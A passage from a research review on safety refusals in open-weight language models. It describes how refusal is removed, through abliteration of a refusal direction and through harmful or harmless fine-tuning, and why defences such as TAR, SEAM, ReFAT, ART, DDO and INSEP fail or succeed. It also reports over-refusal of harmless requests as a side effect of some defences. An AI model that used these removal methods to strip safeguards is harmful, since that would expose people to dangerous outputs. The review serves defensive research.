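Suppressing refusals worked less uniformly. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. Removing a direction computed from all 11 categories worked more broadly. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of internal features that all refusals share, plus specialised features for particular topics and styles. They tested only three models, of 7 to 9 billion weights, and make no claim about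 much larger ones.

The most direct attempt to count refusal's dimensions is *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026). Under its definition, a behaviour needs t dimensions if control keeps improving as researchers use more directions, up to t, and then levels off, both when they add the behaviour and when they suppress it.

In two small models, a single direction was enough to control safety refusals. Three ways of calculating it gave different directions that worked about equally well. But when a model was instructed to refuse everything, including a harmless question about nuclear fission and fusion, even five directions did not reliably control its refusals.

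Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content. Arditi and colleagues found that, with the refusal direction removed, the 7-billion-weight version gave harmful answers to about 80% of test requests without that prompt, but to only 23% with it. They suspected that the model had lost its own tendency to refuse but could still follow an instruction to refuse.

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Suppressing one direction is often enough to switch off safety refusals, even though the models also contain other directions that can control them. For open-weight safety, the first finding matters more at present, because the extra directions give no protection if an attacker needs to suppress only one. Their existence does show that refusal could in principle be less concentrated, and some defences try to spread it out or hide it. *INSEP* (Brugere,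 Jiang and colleagues, 2026), for example, makes harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction.

### What else changes when refusal is removed

If the refusal direction encoded only refusal, removing it would leave the model's other behavior unchanged, and early results came close to this. Arditi and colleagues tested the largest model in each of five families and found that scores on standard tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points. But TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

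Those tests measure what a model can do, but what it tends to do can also change. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for such changes with a task unrelated to harm. Models received analysts' briefs and a debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then had to bet on whether its shares would rise or fall. The task covered 60 companies over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each decision. The study tested Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, each in its original form and with refusal removed, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The original models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

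| Change after refusal was removed | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Bets that a share would rise | +12.2 percentage points | +7.4 percentage points |
| Words expressing uncertainty, per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Average stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |

The altered models were more optimistic than the originals given the same evidence, and no better at predicting the market. Lost competence doesn't seem to explain the change, because the altered Qwen followed the task's instructions as well as the original did and its bets still shifted.

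The optimism result is the strongest because Fafuła registered that prediction before collecting the data. The finding about uncertain language is more tentative because Fafuła finalized the word list only after the run. A registered prediction about very low confidence failed because hardly any version expressed such low confidence. The same publisher made both altered models, so copies edited by other people might behave differently.

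Fafuła also had to discard one full set of results because the altered Gemma came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions. This could easily have been mistaken for an effect of removing refusal, so anyone comparing original and altered models has to check for formatting differences.

A person who downloads an "uncensored" model to analyse investments may therefore get different advice as well as fewer refusals. This may be because the difference between averages captures more than refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues' directions have milder side effects, which fits that explanation, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the optimism.

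### How training installs a refusal

This research would have some value even if no refusal could ever survive tampering. Developers train models to do many things without fully knowing how the training works, and refusal is a convenient case to study because it is easy to detect, researchers can switch it on and off, and some developers publish versions of a model from before and after refusal training.

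In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) found little sign that safety training teaches a model what is harmful. They studied 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The researchers could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the base models' activations, and chat training didn't systematically make this easier.

Each layer of these models has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a second part, called an MLP, then processes each token separately. To see what each part contributes, the team converted activations partway through the network into predictions about the next word, and computed

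refusal score = log(total for refusal words) − log(total for compliance words)

where each total adds up how strongly the activations favour words of that kind. They measured how much each part of each layer raised the score, and how much more it did so for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

After chat training, the MLPs' push towards refusal was stronger in all 18 pairs, and more of it came from late in the network. The median share from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. Altering the early attention outputs shifted the refusal score, and restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values undid much of that shift. So chat training seems mainly to link a distinction the model could already make to refusal. This would also help explain why removing refusal leaves the model's recognition of harm intact.

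The team also looked at six models that reason before answering. Harmfulness stayed readable throughout the reasoning, but the push towards refusal stayed weak until just before the answer began, then jumped. The jump came at the same place with reasoning switched off. In these models, at least, reasoning doesn't seem to build up the refusal gradually.

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) uses the published training stages of OLMo 2 1B to study why refusal ends up so concentrated. The base model had no working refusal direction. One was present after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy example answers, and its orientation stayed nearly the same through the later stages.

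Labunets traces the concentration partly to how the example refusals begin. In training, the error on the first word of an answer pushes the model's final activations in the direction

w − W·p

Here w is the model's vector for the correct first word, p is the model's current set of predicted probabilities, and W·p is the average of all the words' vectors weighted by those probabilities. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I'm sorry", w is the same every time, and training pushes very different harmful requests in a similar direction.

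Stable rank measures roughly how many directions a set of vectors is spread over. For the first words of the refusals, it equals 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common word, so it is 1 if all refusals start with the same word and 4 if they are split equally among four words. The model's activations for refused requests had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

Labunets then trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings for the refusals. With more variety, the activations spread over more directions, and suppressing a single direction removed fewer refusals. The experiment used one very small model, and Labunets doubts that varied openings would be a complete defence. But the result suggests that the single direction may be partly a product of repetitive training data, in which case developers could change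 it. Because the questions were harmless, the effect may not be specific to safety.

The training method also affects how a model represents refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares three methods on three models of 8 or 9 billion weights, and finds that each method produced a refusal direction different from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. In Qwen3 8B, two of the methods concentrated the refusal signal in the middle layers. The third, which included reasoning in the training examples, made the signal rise gradually through the network.

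Earlier training can also affect refusals in ways that appear only after later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) follows six versions of a model that saw different material near the end of their initial training. After supervised fine-tuning, the version that had seen safety material did not differ significantly in refusals from any of the other five. All six then went through the same preference training, which rewards a model for producing the better of two answers. After that, the safety version refused significantly more than four of the others, so a developer who had stopped testing after supervised fine-tuning would have missed the difference.

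## Fine-tuning and the durability of refusal

If a business fine-tunes an open model on harmless material, such as a few thousand old customer-service conversations, the model may refuse fewer harmful requests afterward.

### Losing refusals by accident

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that training on standard, harmless sets of instructions and answers could weaken a model's refusals (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations that researchers have proposed since. Refusal training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, or may depend on a small share of the weights. Either would make refusals easy to disturb. A model also learns from far more text in its initial training than in its refusal training, and further training may let it return towards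 its earlier behaviour.

The choice of harmless data matters too. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers chose harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal calculations. Fine-tuning on those examples degraded safety, and a business can't easily spot them by reading.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, offer a related explanation. If harmful and harmless training push the weights in similar directions, harmless training could have some of the effects of harmful training. They compared the two using gradients, which list how the model's error on a batch of training examples would change with each weight, and so which way to adjust the weights. When they plotted gradients for harmful and harmless examples in Llama 2 7B, the two kinds overlapped. But the plot left out the main way in which the gradients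 varied, along which the two kinds differed clearly, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The same team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 2,000 harmless questions that sound sensitive, with answers from another model. In a separate test, the share of harmless requests the model refused fell from 24% to 14%, which a developer would welcome, but the share of harmful requests it refused also fell, from 100% to 90%.

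Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *TamperBench*. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after deliberate attacks on its safeguards. Both figures come from a search for the training settings that did the most damage. No honest developer would run such a search, so 0.35 shows what could happen through bad luck more than what usually happens.

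### Measuring resistance to deliberate removal

Deliberately removing safeguards takes little effort. Wang and colleagues cite another result from the 2023 paper, in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples was enough to undo its safeguards, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

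To compare models, researchers need an exact measure of tamper resistance. Hossain and colleagues use the harm a model produces after the most damaging change they can find that leaves its general ability nearly intact. In symbols, this is

max harm(a(θ)) over all tested changes a, where ability(a(θ)) ≥ 0.9 × ability(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's original weights and a(θ) for its weights or activations after the change. A lower result means the model is more resistant.

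The condition on ability is needed because it is easy to make a model that no longer refuses but is also useless. Without the condition, the team's search for the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B produced a model whose accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning had fallen from 59% to 18%. Its answers scored as harmful, but such a damaged model would probably be little help with anything difficult. The team accepts that some attackers could ignore the condition. Someone who only wants abusive messages, for example, may not care whether the model can still do mathematics.

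This measure has two weaknesses. It covers only the changes that somebody has tested, so a better attack could always make the result worse. It also compares the altered model with the version the developer released, so it misses any ability the model lost because of the defence. As Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a developer could get excellent tamper resistance by replacing the weights with random noise. A fair comparison therefore has to report how capable the defended model was before anyone altered it.

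### Where a defence can act

Before release, a developer can change its safety training to make refusals harder to remove through fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, whoever runs the training can mix in examples of refusals or limit how much the weights change. Afterwards, they can repair the model with more safety training or small edits to its weights.

A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can require all of these measures. A developer that has published the weights can rely only on what it did before release. The customer-service business may be willing to add some refusals to its training data, but someone who wants the refusals gone will skip that step.

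Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed fifteen methods for use before release and found two broad strategies. What they call anchoring tries to stop harmful training from working. Self-destruction lets harmful training proceed but makes it ruin the model's general ability. An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so either strategy would be enough if it worked.

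### Training against simulated attackers

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is the best-known anchoring method. Tamirisa and colleagues start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and then repeat the following steps:

1. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model on harmful material for 64 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights.
2. Measure how unsafe the attacked version has become.
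3. Work out which adjustments would make that version safer, and apply them to the original model.
4. Adjust the original model to preserve its ordinary abilities as well.

The aim is to find weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × (average of L_safety(attack(θ)) over simulated attacks) + λ₂ × L_ability(θ)

L_safety is high when the attacked model is unsafe, L_ability is high when the defended model has lost ordinary skills, and the two λs set their weights. Unlike ordinary refusal training, which improves the safety of θ itself, TAR improves the safety of the model an attacker would end up with.

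Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of a 64-step attack would take a great deal of computation. The team therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies to the original model the same adjustment that would help the attacked version. This is an approximation, but it makes the method practical.

The choice of L_safety mattered a great deal. Earlier researchers had tried to maximize the attacker's error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried something similar, the model learned to produce huge errors for the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. For hazardous knowledge, they instead rewarded the attacked model for making its next-word predictions as uncertain as possible, which eventually held the simulated attacker back for all 64 steps. For refusals, they used a measure that rewards a model for favoring a refusal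 over a harmful answer.

TAR did much better at restricting knowledge than at preserving refusals. Llama 3 8B Instruct originally answered 70.5% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. With TAR, it answered 28.1% correctly, and an average of 35.2% after 26 fine-tuning attacks. The best of the other methods averaged 61.3% after the same attacks. However, TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions outside biology from 67.3% to 54.7%.

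In the refusal experiment, jailbreaks succeeded 72.5% of the time on the ordinary model after fine-tuning attacks, and 63.9% of the time on the TAR model. (The paper's running text gives 61.7% for TAR.) This small gain came with a substantial drop in the model's score on a ten-point conversation test, from 8.1 to 6.3. For refusal, these results deserve more weight than the biology ones.

### Making harmful training self-defeating

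Wang and colleagues' self-destructive method, SEAM, trains a model so that the gradient for harmful examples points in the opposite direction to the gradient for harmless ones. Suppose a model had only two weights, and learning from harmful examples meant raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 2. SEAM tries to make learning from harmless examples lower the first by 1 and raise the second by 2. Training the model to be harmful then also makes it worse at harmless tasks.

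SEAM minimises three terms together:

L = L_unlearn + α × L_refuse + β × similarity(g_harmful, g_harmless)

The similarity term, which serves as the trap, is lowest, at −1, when the two gradients g are exactly opposed. L_unlearn increases the model's error on harmful answers before release, so an attacker has to train for longer and does more damage along the way. L_refuse trains ordinary refusals.

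The team removed each term in turn. Without L_refuse, the model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing even before any attack. Without the similarity term, the attacks left its general ability largely unharmed, so the trap seems to cause the self-destruction.

In one of the harder tests, the team built SEAM using half of the categories in a set of harmful questions, then attacked the model with questions from the other half. The table gives harm and general ability as percentages for four of the attack strengths they reported.

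| Attack | Ordinary model: harm | Ordinary model: ability | SEAM: harm | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| Next weakest | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The strongest attack worked on the ordinary model but wrecked the one with SEAM, as intended. The weakest attack narrowly succeeds against SEAM by a standard the team uses elsewhere in the paper, which counts a model as compromised if harm exceeds 10% while ability stays above 30%. The team reports that no attack in that other set of tests met this standard.

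In these experiments, SEAM left the model almost as useful to honest users. The defended model averaged 50.8% on tests of general ability, against 51.6% for the original, and it learned new tasks from harmless fine-tuning about as well. After the fine-tuning on sensitive but harmless questions described earlier, it refused 98% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for the undefended model.

The obvious countermeasure is an attack designed to preserve the model's general ability. The team tried a few and reported that SEAM withstood them, but they acknowledge that such attacks need more study and that nobody knows whether the method works on very large models. Neither TamperBench nor the experiments by Zloczower and colleagues included SEAM, so the encouraging results come only from the team that developed it.

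### What TamperBench found

Before TamperBench, most researchers who proposed defences chose their own attacks, test questions and definition of success, which made the results hard to compare. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two were harmless fine-tuning, six were forms of harmful fine-tuning, and one altered the model's activations. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 sets of training choices and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general-ability score by no more than 10%.

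All 21 models had worst-case harm scores above 0.74. This was to be expected from the base models among them, but the ordinary chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights did no better, with worst-case scores of 0.86 to 0.90. Most of the five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct to which other researchers had added defences did no better either.

TAR was a partial exception. It lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to about 0.76, but even before any attack, the TAR model answered only about 18% of the general-ability questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. A developer is unlikely to give up more than half of a model's general-ability score for that much protection.

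Those tests used models that the defences' inventors had published. The team also built seven defences themselves, including five that the published models did not cover, and applied each to three models. Four of the seven left the average harm from deliberate attacks within 0.04 of the undefended figure on the two chat models. Two others reduced the Llama models' general ability scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to below 0.1, and most of the harm still came back after an attack. TAR reduced average harm from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

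Larger models don't seem to be safer. In a smaller set of tests, Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

An earlier abstract for *TamperBench* named Triplet as a leading defence. The KDD 2026 conference version omits this claim and concludes that current defences largely fail. Brugere and colleagues got a similar result from their own short harmful fine-tuning test. All seven defences they tried scored within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four did worse than it. Because the test barely distinguished the defences, they left harmful fine-tuning out of their main comparison.

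### Claimed resistance and outside tests

According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report resistance to training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred training steps at most. The gap is smaller than it seems because one step usually uses several examples. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples would take about 310 steps.

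The comparison is clearer for TAR because both groups measured attacks in steps. Tamirisa and colleagues originally claimed that TAR resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) broke it with 1,000 steps in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps in the current version of their paper.

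Qi and colleagues first repeated the TAR inventors' own attacks using the inventors' code. They ran each of three attacks five times, changing only the random choices in training. The inventors had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third restored biology accuracy to about 45%. For each attack, the best of the five new runs passed 60%, which is close to the model's accuracy before TAR. The inventors' figures fell within the range of the new results, so they had reported real runs that happened to go well for the defence.

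An attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If an attack works one time in three, at least one of five tries will succeed about 87% of the time. Zhang (2025) also found that the same attack on TAR succeeded from some random starting points and failed from others, although TAR still did better than no safeguard.

Averages can hide this problem. Of the 28 attacks in the original biology evaluation of TAR, 20 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings, and the headline result was the mean across all 28. That mean is a reasonable guide to what a careless attacker would achieve, but not a good guide to what a determined attacker would, because a determined attacker will use whichever attack works best.

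Qi and colleagues also tested RepNoise, a defence designed to scramble a model's internal representation of harmful material. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the order of the examples, the worst of five runs was about as harmful as the undefended model at two of the three attack strengths. Training on just 100 harmless examples also restored much of the harmful behaviour. In models defended with TAR, biology knowledge likewise returned after training on material that contained none of it. Both methods seem to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, which protects less well than filtering it out of the training data.

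They suspect that TAR works partly by making the first few steps of an attack unstable. Tamirisa and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness in earlier methods and designed TAR to avoid it.

Even a defence that survives repeated runs may fail if the attacker trains for longer. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models and attacked each at three strengths. Each run passed through the harmful data three times, and they measured the model at 21 points. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. This counts any increase, however small, but the average was 0.37 on the same 0-to-1 scale that TamperBench uses. Under the strongest attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the final scores of all six defended models were within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

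Some results were better. One defence kept harm low on one model throughout, and in several runs harm rose only as general ability fell, which is the aim of a self-destructive defence. But the developer must choose a defence before release, and the attacker can then choose how long to train.

*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) tracked models throughout an attack by multiplying a safety score by an ability score every 100 steps, so a model had to keep both high to do well. TAR stayed safe but came last of 11 models because its general ability collapsed. Two small models with no special defence ranked highest, perhaps partly because the safety score was the error rate on hazardous biology questions, and a model that never knew much biology does well on that.

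Developers rarely publish such tests of their own releases. When they wrote their paper, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of harmful fine-tuning before release.

### Whether a removable safeguard is worth having

Building a safeguard may seem pointless if somebody can undo it in minutes. Casper and colleagues take this objection seriously, noting that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows whether finding suitable training data would slow an attacker much.

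One reply is that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to certifying safes. One common rating means that a safe withstood an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers find this useful because it specifies the tools and the time, and a defence for an open model could come with a similar statement. But someone who removes a model's safeguards can share the altered model with everyone, whereas opening one safe does not open any others.

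The second reply is that safeguards can protect honest developers, who aren't trying to remove them. Qi and colleagues count this as progress, provided that the people who propose a safeguard say clearly which kind of protection it offers.

Another TamperBench experiment bears on both replies. Hossain and colleagues designed a weaker attack, with much less training and only 2% harmful examples. They tuned two defences against it, then searched again for the most damaging version of the attack. The defences were Booster, which simulates a single step of harmful training and penalises the model for learning from it, and TAR-V, another team's implementation of TAR.

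| Defence and model | Harm after weaker attack, without tuned defence | With tuned defence |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3 8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama 3 8B (base) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR-V, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Against the full-strength attack, harm was at least 0.82 whichever defence and settings the team used. These defences can force an attacker to use a strong attack instead of a weak one, but the strong attack still takes few resources. For determined attackers, this is weak support for premise 4, that research can make safeguards meaningfully more durable.

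The case for using these defences is stronger for honest developers. A business that accidentally included a little harmful material in its training data would face roughly the same situation as the weaker attack, and a fall from 0.56 to 0.07 would be well worth having. However, the benefit varies a lot between models, and tuned Booster still reduced Llama 3 8B Instruct's general ability by 8 percentage points. RepNoise also failed after 100 harmless examples, which suggests that a defence built to resist attackers won't necessarily help with accidents.

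Honest developers can also add refusals to their own training data and test the model again before they use it. Protection built in before release matters most for developers who don't know that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and so don't check.

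## Defences against removal of the refusal direction

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that safeguards against fine-tuning can fail when someone removes refusal by other means. Defences such as TAR and SEAM interfere with learning from harmful examples, but abliteration involves no learning. A defence against abliteration has to stop attackers from finding the refusal direction by comparing average activations, or keep the model able to refuse after that direction is removed.

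*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar failures and argues that developers should test how a model responds to changes in its prompts, activations and weights before they release it.

### Teaching a model to refuse without the direction

One approach is to take the refusal direction away during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, call their version ReFAT. They trained three chat models of 7 or 8 billion weights on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. For a share p of the harmful requests, they first removed the direction from the model's activations. Averaged over the examples, the training minimises

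L = −p × log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed)
− (1 − p) × log P(refusal | harmful request)
− log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the example answer. Training moves the direction, so the team recalculated it every four steps.

Before ReFAT, removing the refusal direction produced harmful answers 53% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 93% of the time in Gemma 7B. After ReFAT, those rates fell to 10% and 19%. Ordinary refusal training on the same data only reduced Llama's rate to 51%, so most of its improvement seems to come from training with the direction removed. Some jailbreak prompts still worked, often by steering the model into another language or into slang. The team had calculated the direction from much more conventional requests and thought a more varied set would help.

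Other researchers have had mixed results with ReFAT. Muhamed, Diab and Smith tried it on six models in *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026). Removal succeeded less than 10% of the time on four of them, but more than half the time on the other two. Llama with ReFAT also refused about 40% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 5% for the original model. In a larger test by Brugere and colleagues, models with ReFAT gave more harmful answers on average than models with no defence. The researchers had to rebuild ReFAT from its published description, which could explain part of the gap. The method seems sensitive to the model and to the details of training.

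Kuo and colleagues proposed a related method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates edits to the weights instead of the activations. At each training step, they find the simulated edit that makes harmful answers most likely. They then compute the adjustments that would make those answers less likely in the edited model and apply them to the original, a shortcut similar to the one used in TAR.

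On Gemma 3 1B, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, but raised the model's refusals of harmless requests from none to 11%. The success rates look high partly because the team generally let an attacker try many edits on each request and counted the attack as successful if any one of them worked. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART cut abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning's unchanged at about 77%. With TAR and ART together, abliteration succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%. The two defences make up for some of each other's weaknesses, but a 67% success rate for abliteration is still a poor result for a safeguard.

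### Spreading refusal over a longer answer

Labunets's experiment with varied openings suggested that refusal ends up concentrated partly because refusals all start the same way. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, had already tried changing the refusals. They used GPT-4o to write 4,289 "extended refusals", each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. When asked about faking email addresses for phishing, a model trained on these explains what email spoofing is, declines to give techniques, and describes the harm that phishing does. The team mixed the refusals with 5,711 ordinary questions and answers to keep the models helpful.

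| Model | Refusals after abliteration, original model | Refusals after abliteration, extended-refusal model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

These are large differences for such a simple change. The judge that scored refusals only sorted answers into safe and unsafe, so it may have counted gibberish as refusal. But 89% of the altered Llama model's answers were coherent, and the two Qwen models had even higher rates, so gibberish probably accounts for no more than about 11 points of any figure. Abliteration also lowered the scores of the extended-refusal versions of Llama and the smaller Qwen by about five points on a test of general knowledge. This suggests that refusal had become harder to separate from everything else the model does, which is good for the defender.

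Abu Shairah and colleagues tested extended refusal on only three small models, against one kind of removal, and they acknowledge that its longer refusals could annoy users. Brugere and colleagues left the method out of their comparison.

### Planting a decoy

Muhamed and colleagues leave the model's refusal mechanism alone and try to mislead anyone who looks for it. Their method, DDO, takes over a few neurons that contribute little to the model's output. On harmful requests, these neurons add a large signal that has nothing to do with refusal:

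decoy = s × βa² × σ(βa) × u

Here a measures how far the activations extend along the refusal direction, and u is a direction perpendicular to it. The constants s and β set the signal's strength, and σ is the same function as in Anthropic's probe. When a is negative, σ keeps the decoy small. When a is large and positive, doubling a makes the decoy about four times as strong.

In the earlier two-number example, the averages for harmful and harmless requests differ by (3, 0). If the decoy adds (0, 30) to the harmful average, the difference becomes (3, 30), which points within 6 degrees of the decoy. An attacker who removes that direction should remove mostly the decoy.

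On Llama 3 8B, DDO cut the success rate of standard removal from 85% to 1.8%. Decoys in random directions only cut it to 72%, so DDO adjusts its decoys by simulating a removal and penalising any change in the model's output. DDO kept the success rate below 10% in all six model families in the main comparison. A training run on Llama 3 8B took about two minutes on a single processor.

Stronger attacks succeeded more often against DDO. An automated search over weight edits succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 89% on the undefended model. An attacker who repeatedly re-measured the refusal direction on the defended model succeeded up to 65% of the time. RepBend, which retrains how a model represents harmful requests, and ReFAT did only slightly better, at 58% and 60%. Circuit breakers, which disrupt those representations, did worse, at 75%. ReFAT's figure makes it look more effective than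 it was, because the model's answers had become poor. By the end of the attack, the model scored 4.0 on a ten-point conversation test, compared with 5.8 for DDO.

Adding decoys helps only up to a point. If a defender spreads a fixed total strength B equally over k independent decoy signals, each has strength B/√k, so each of four decoys is half as strong as a single decoy. In the team's tests, using four groups of decoys instead of one improved protection against an attacker who removes many directions at once, but raised the success rate of the simplest removal attack from 10% to 27%.

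*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) proposes another way to hide the refusal direction, called AMRA. It edits the weights so that random patterns carry the refusal signal, then adjusts later layers to respond to these patterns as they did to the original signal. On Llama 3 8B, AMRA raised a refusal score measured after abliteration from 5.7 to 7.8, compared with 10.0 for the intact model. The improvement was larger on Gemma 2 9B, from −16.0 to −1.3, but accuracy in school mathematics fell from 56% to 34%.

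### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

INSEP, a method Brugere and colleagues published in November 2026, aims to close the gap between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. If the two kinds of request overlap along the refusal direction, an attacker who compares the averages finds little to remove.

Each request has a position along the direction, which is a single number. The team measures separability at each layer as

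d = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

where variance describes how widely the positions spread around their mean. If the means are 4 and 0 and both variances are 1, d is 16/2 = 8. If the gap between the means shrinks to 0.5 and the variances stay the same, d is 0.25/2 = 0.125, and the two groups overlap almost completely.

Dividing by the variances prevents training from reducing d just by shrinking the activations. Halving all the activations would halve the gap between the means, but it would also cut the variances to a quarter of their old values, leaving d at 4/0.5 = 8. To reduce d, training has to bring the means closer relative to the spread.

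At each training step, the team draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and picks the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart. They find the layer where d is highest and adjust a small add-on to the weights to reduce d, leaving the original weights fixed. They then recalculate the direction and repeat, for 150 steps by default.

Reducing d alone could ruin the model, since one way to make harmful and harmless requests look alike is to treat them alike. The full objective therefore has three more terms:

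L = λ_d × d/d₀ + λ_r × R + λ_c × C + λ_p × P

d₀ is the separability before training, so the first fraction starts at about 1. R is low when the model still gives the original model's refusals to harmful requests, and C is low when it still gives the original's answers to harmless ones. The team leaves out cases where the original behaved wrongly, so that training won't reinforce its mistakes. P is low when the model refuses a harmful request even after its reply has begun with words of agreement. The λs set the balance, and by default separability and R count twice as much as C and P.

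The team retrained Qwen 2.5 7B without some of these terms to see what each contributed. Removing the separability term raised harm after ordinary abliteration from 0.05 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without C, harm stayed low, but only 59% of answers were coherent and the model refused 29% of harmless requests.

Measurements inside Llama 3.2 1B suggest that INSEP works roughly as intended. In the original model, a random harmful request lay further along the refusal direction than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. After INSEP, this fell to 49%, which is about chance. A different direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but removing it produced very few harmful answers. The defended model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but not in a way that makes refusal easy to remove. This fits the earlier evidence that recognising harm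 and declining to help are separate.

### Comparing seven defences

Brugere and colleagues tested seven defences against five attacks on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The defences were INSEP, ReFAT, ART, AMRA, circuit breakers, Booster and latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to behave safely while an adversary disturbs its activations. Four of the attacks edit the weights to weaken refusal, and the fifth starts the model's reply with words of agreement. Because chance can affect both the defence and the attack, they trained each model three times with each defence and repeated three of the attacks three times on each resulting model.

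They combined the results into one score:

score = (1 − harm) × weakest behaviour × retained ability

Harm is scored from 0 to 1. The weakest behaviour is the lowest of three shares: answers that are coherent, answers that address the question, and harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. Taking the lowest means that a low refusal rate can't offset incoherent answers. Retained ability is the model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge divided by the original model's, capped at 1.

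For INSEP on Qwen 2.5 7B, harm under the five attacks was 0.056, 0.052, 0.076, 0.171 and 0.022, an average of about 0.075. Its weakest behaviour score was 0.936, because it refused 6.4% of harmless requests, and it kept all of its general knowledge. Its score is therefore

(1 − 0.0754) × 0.936 × 1 ≈ 0.865

An attacker who can choose would use the attack that worked best. Replacing average harm with the worst figure gives

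(1 − 0.171) × 0.936 × 1 ≈ 0.776

The table gives both versions for each defence on the same model.

| Defence | Average harm | Worst harm | Weakest behaviour | Score, average harm | Score, worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.075 | 0.171 | 0.936 | 0.865 | 0.776 |
| ART | 0.351 | 0.598 | 0.942 | 0.607 | 0.376 |
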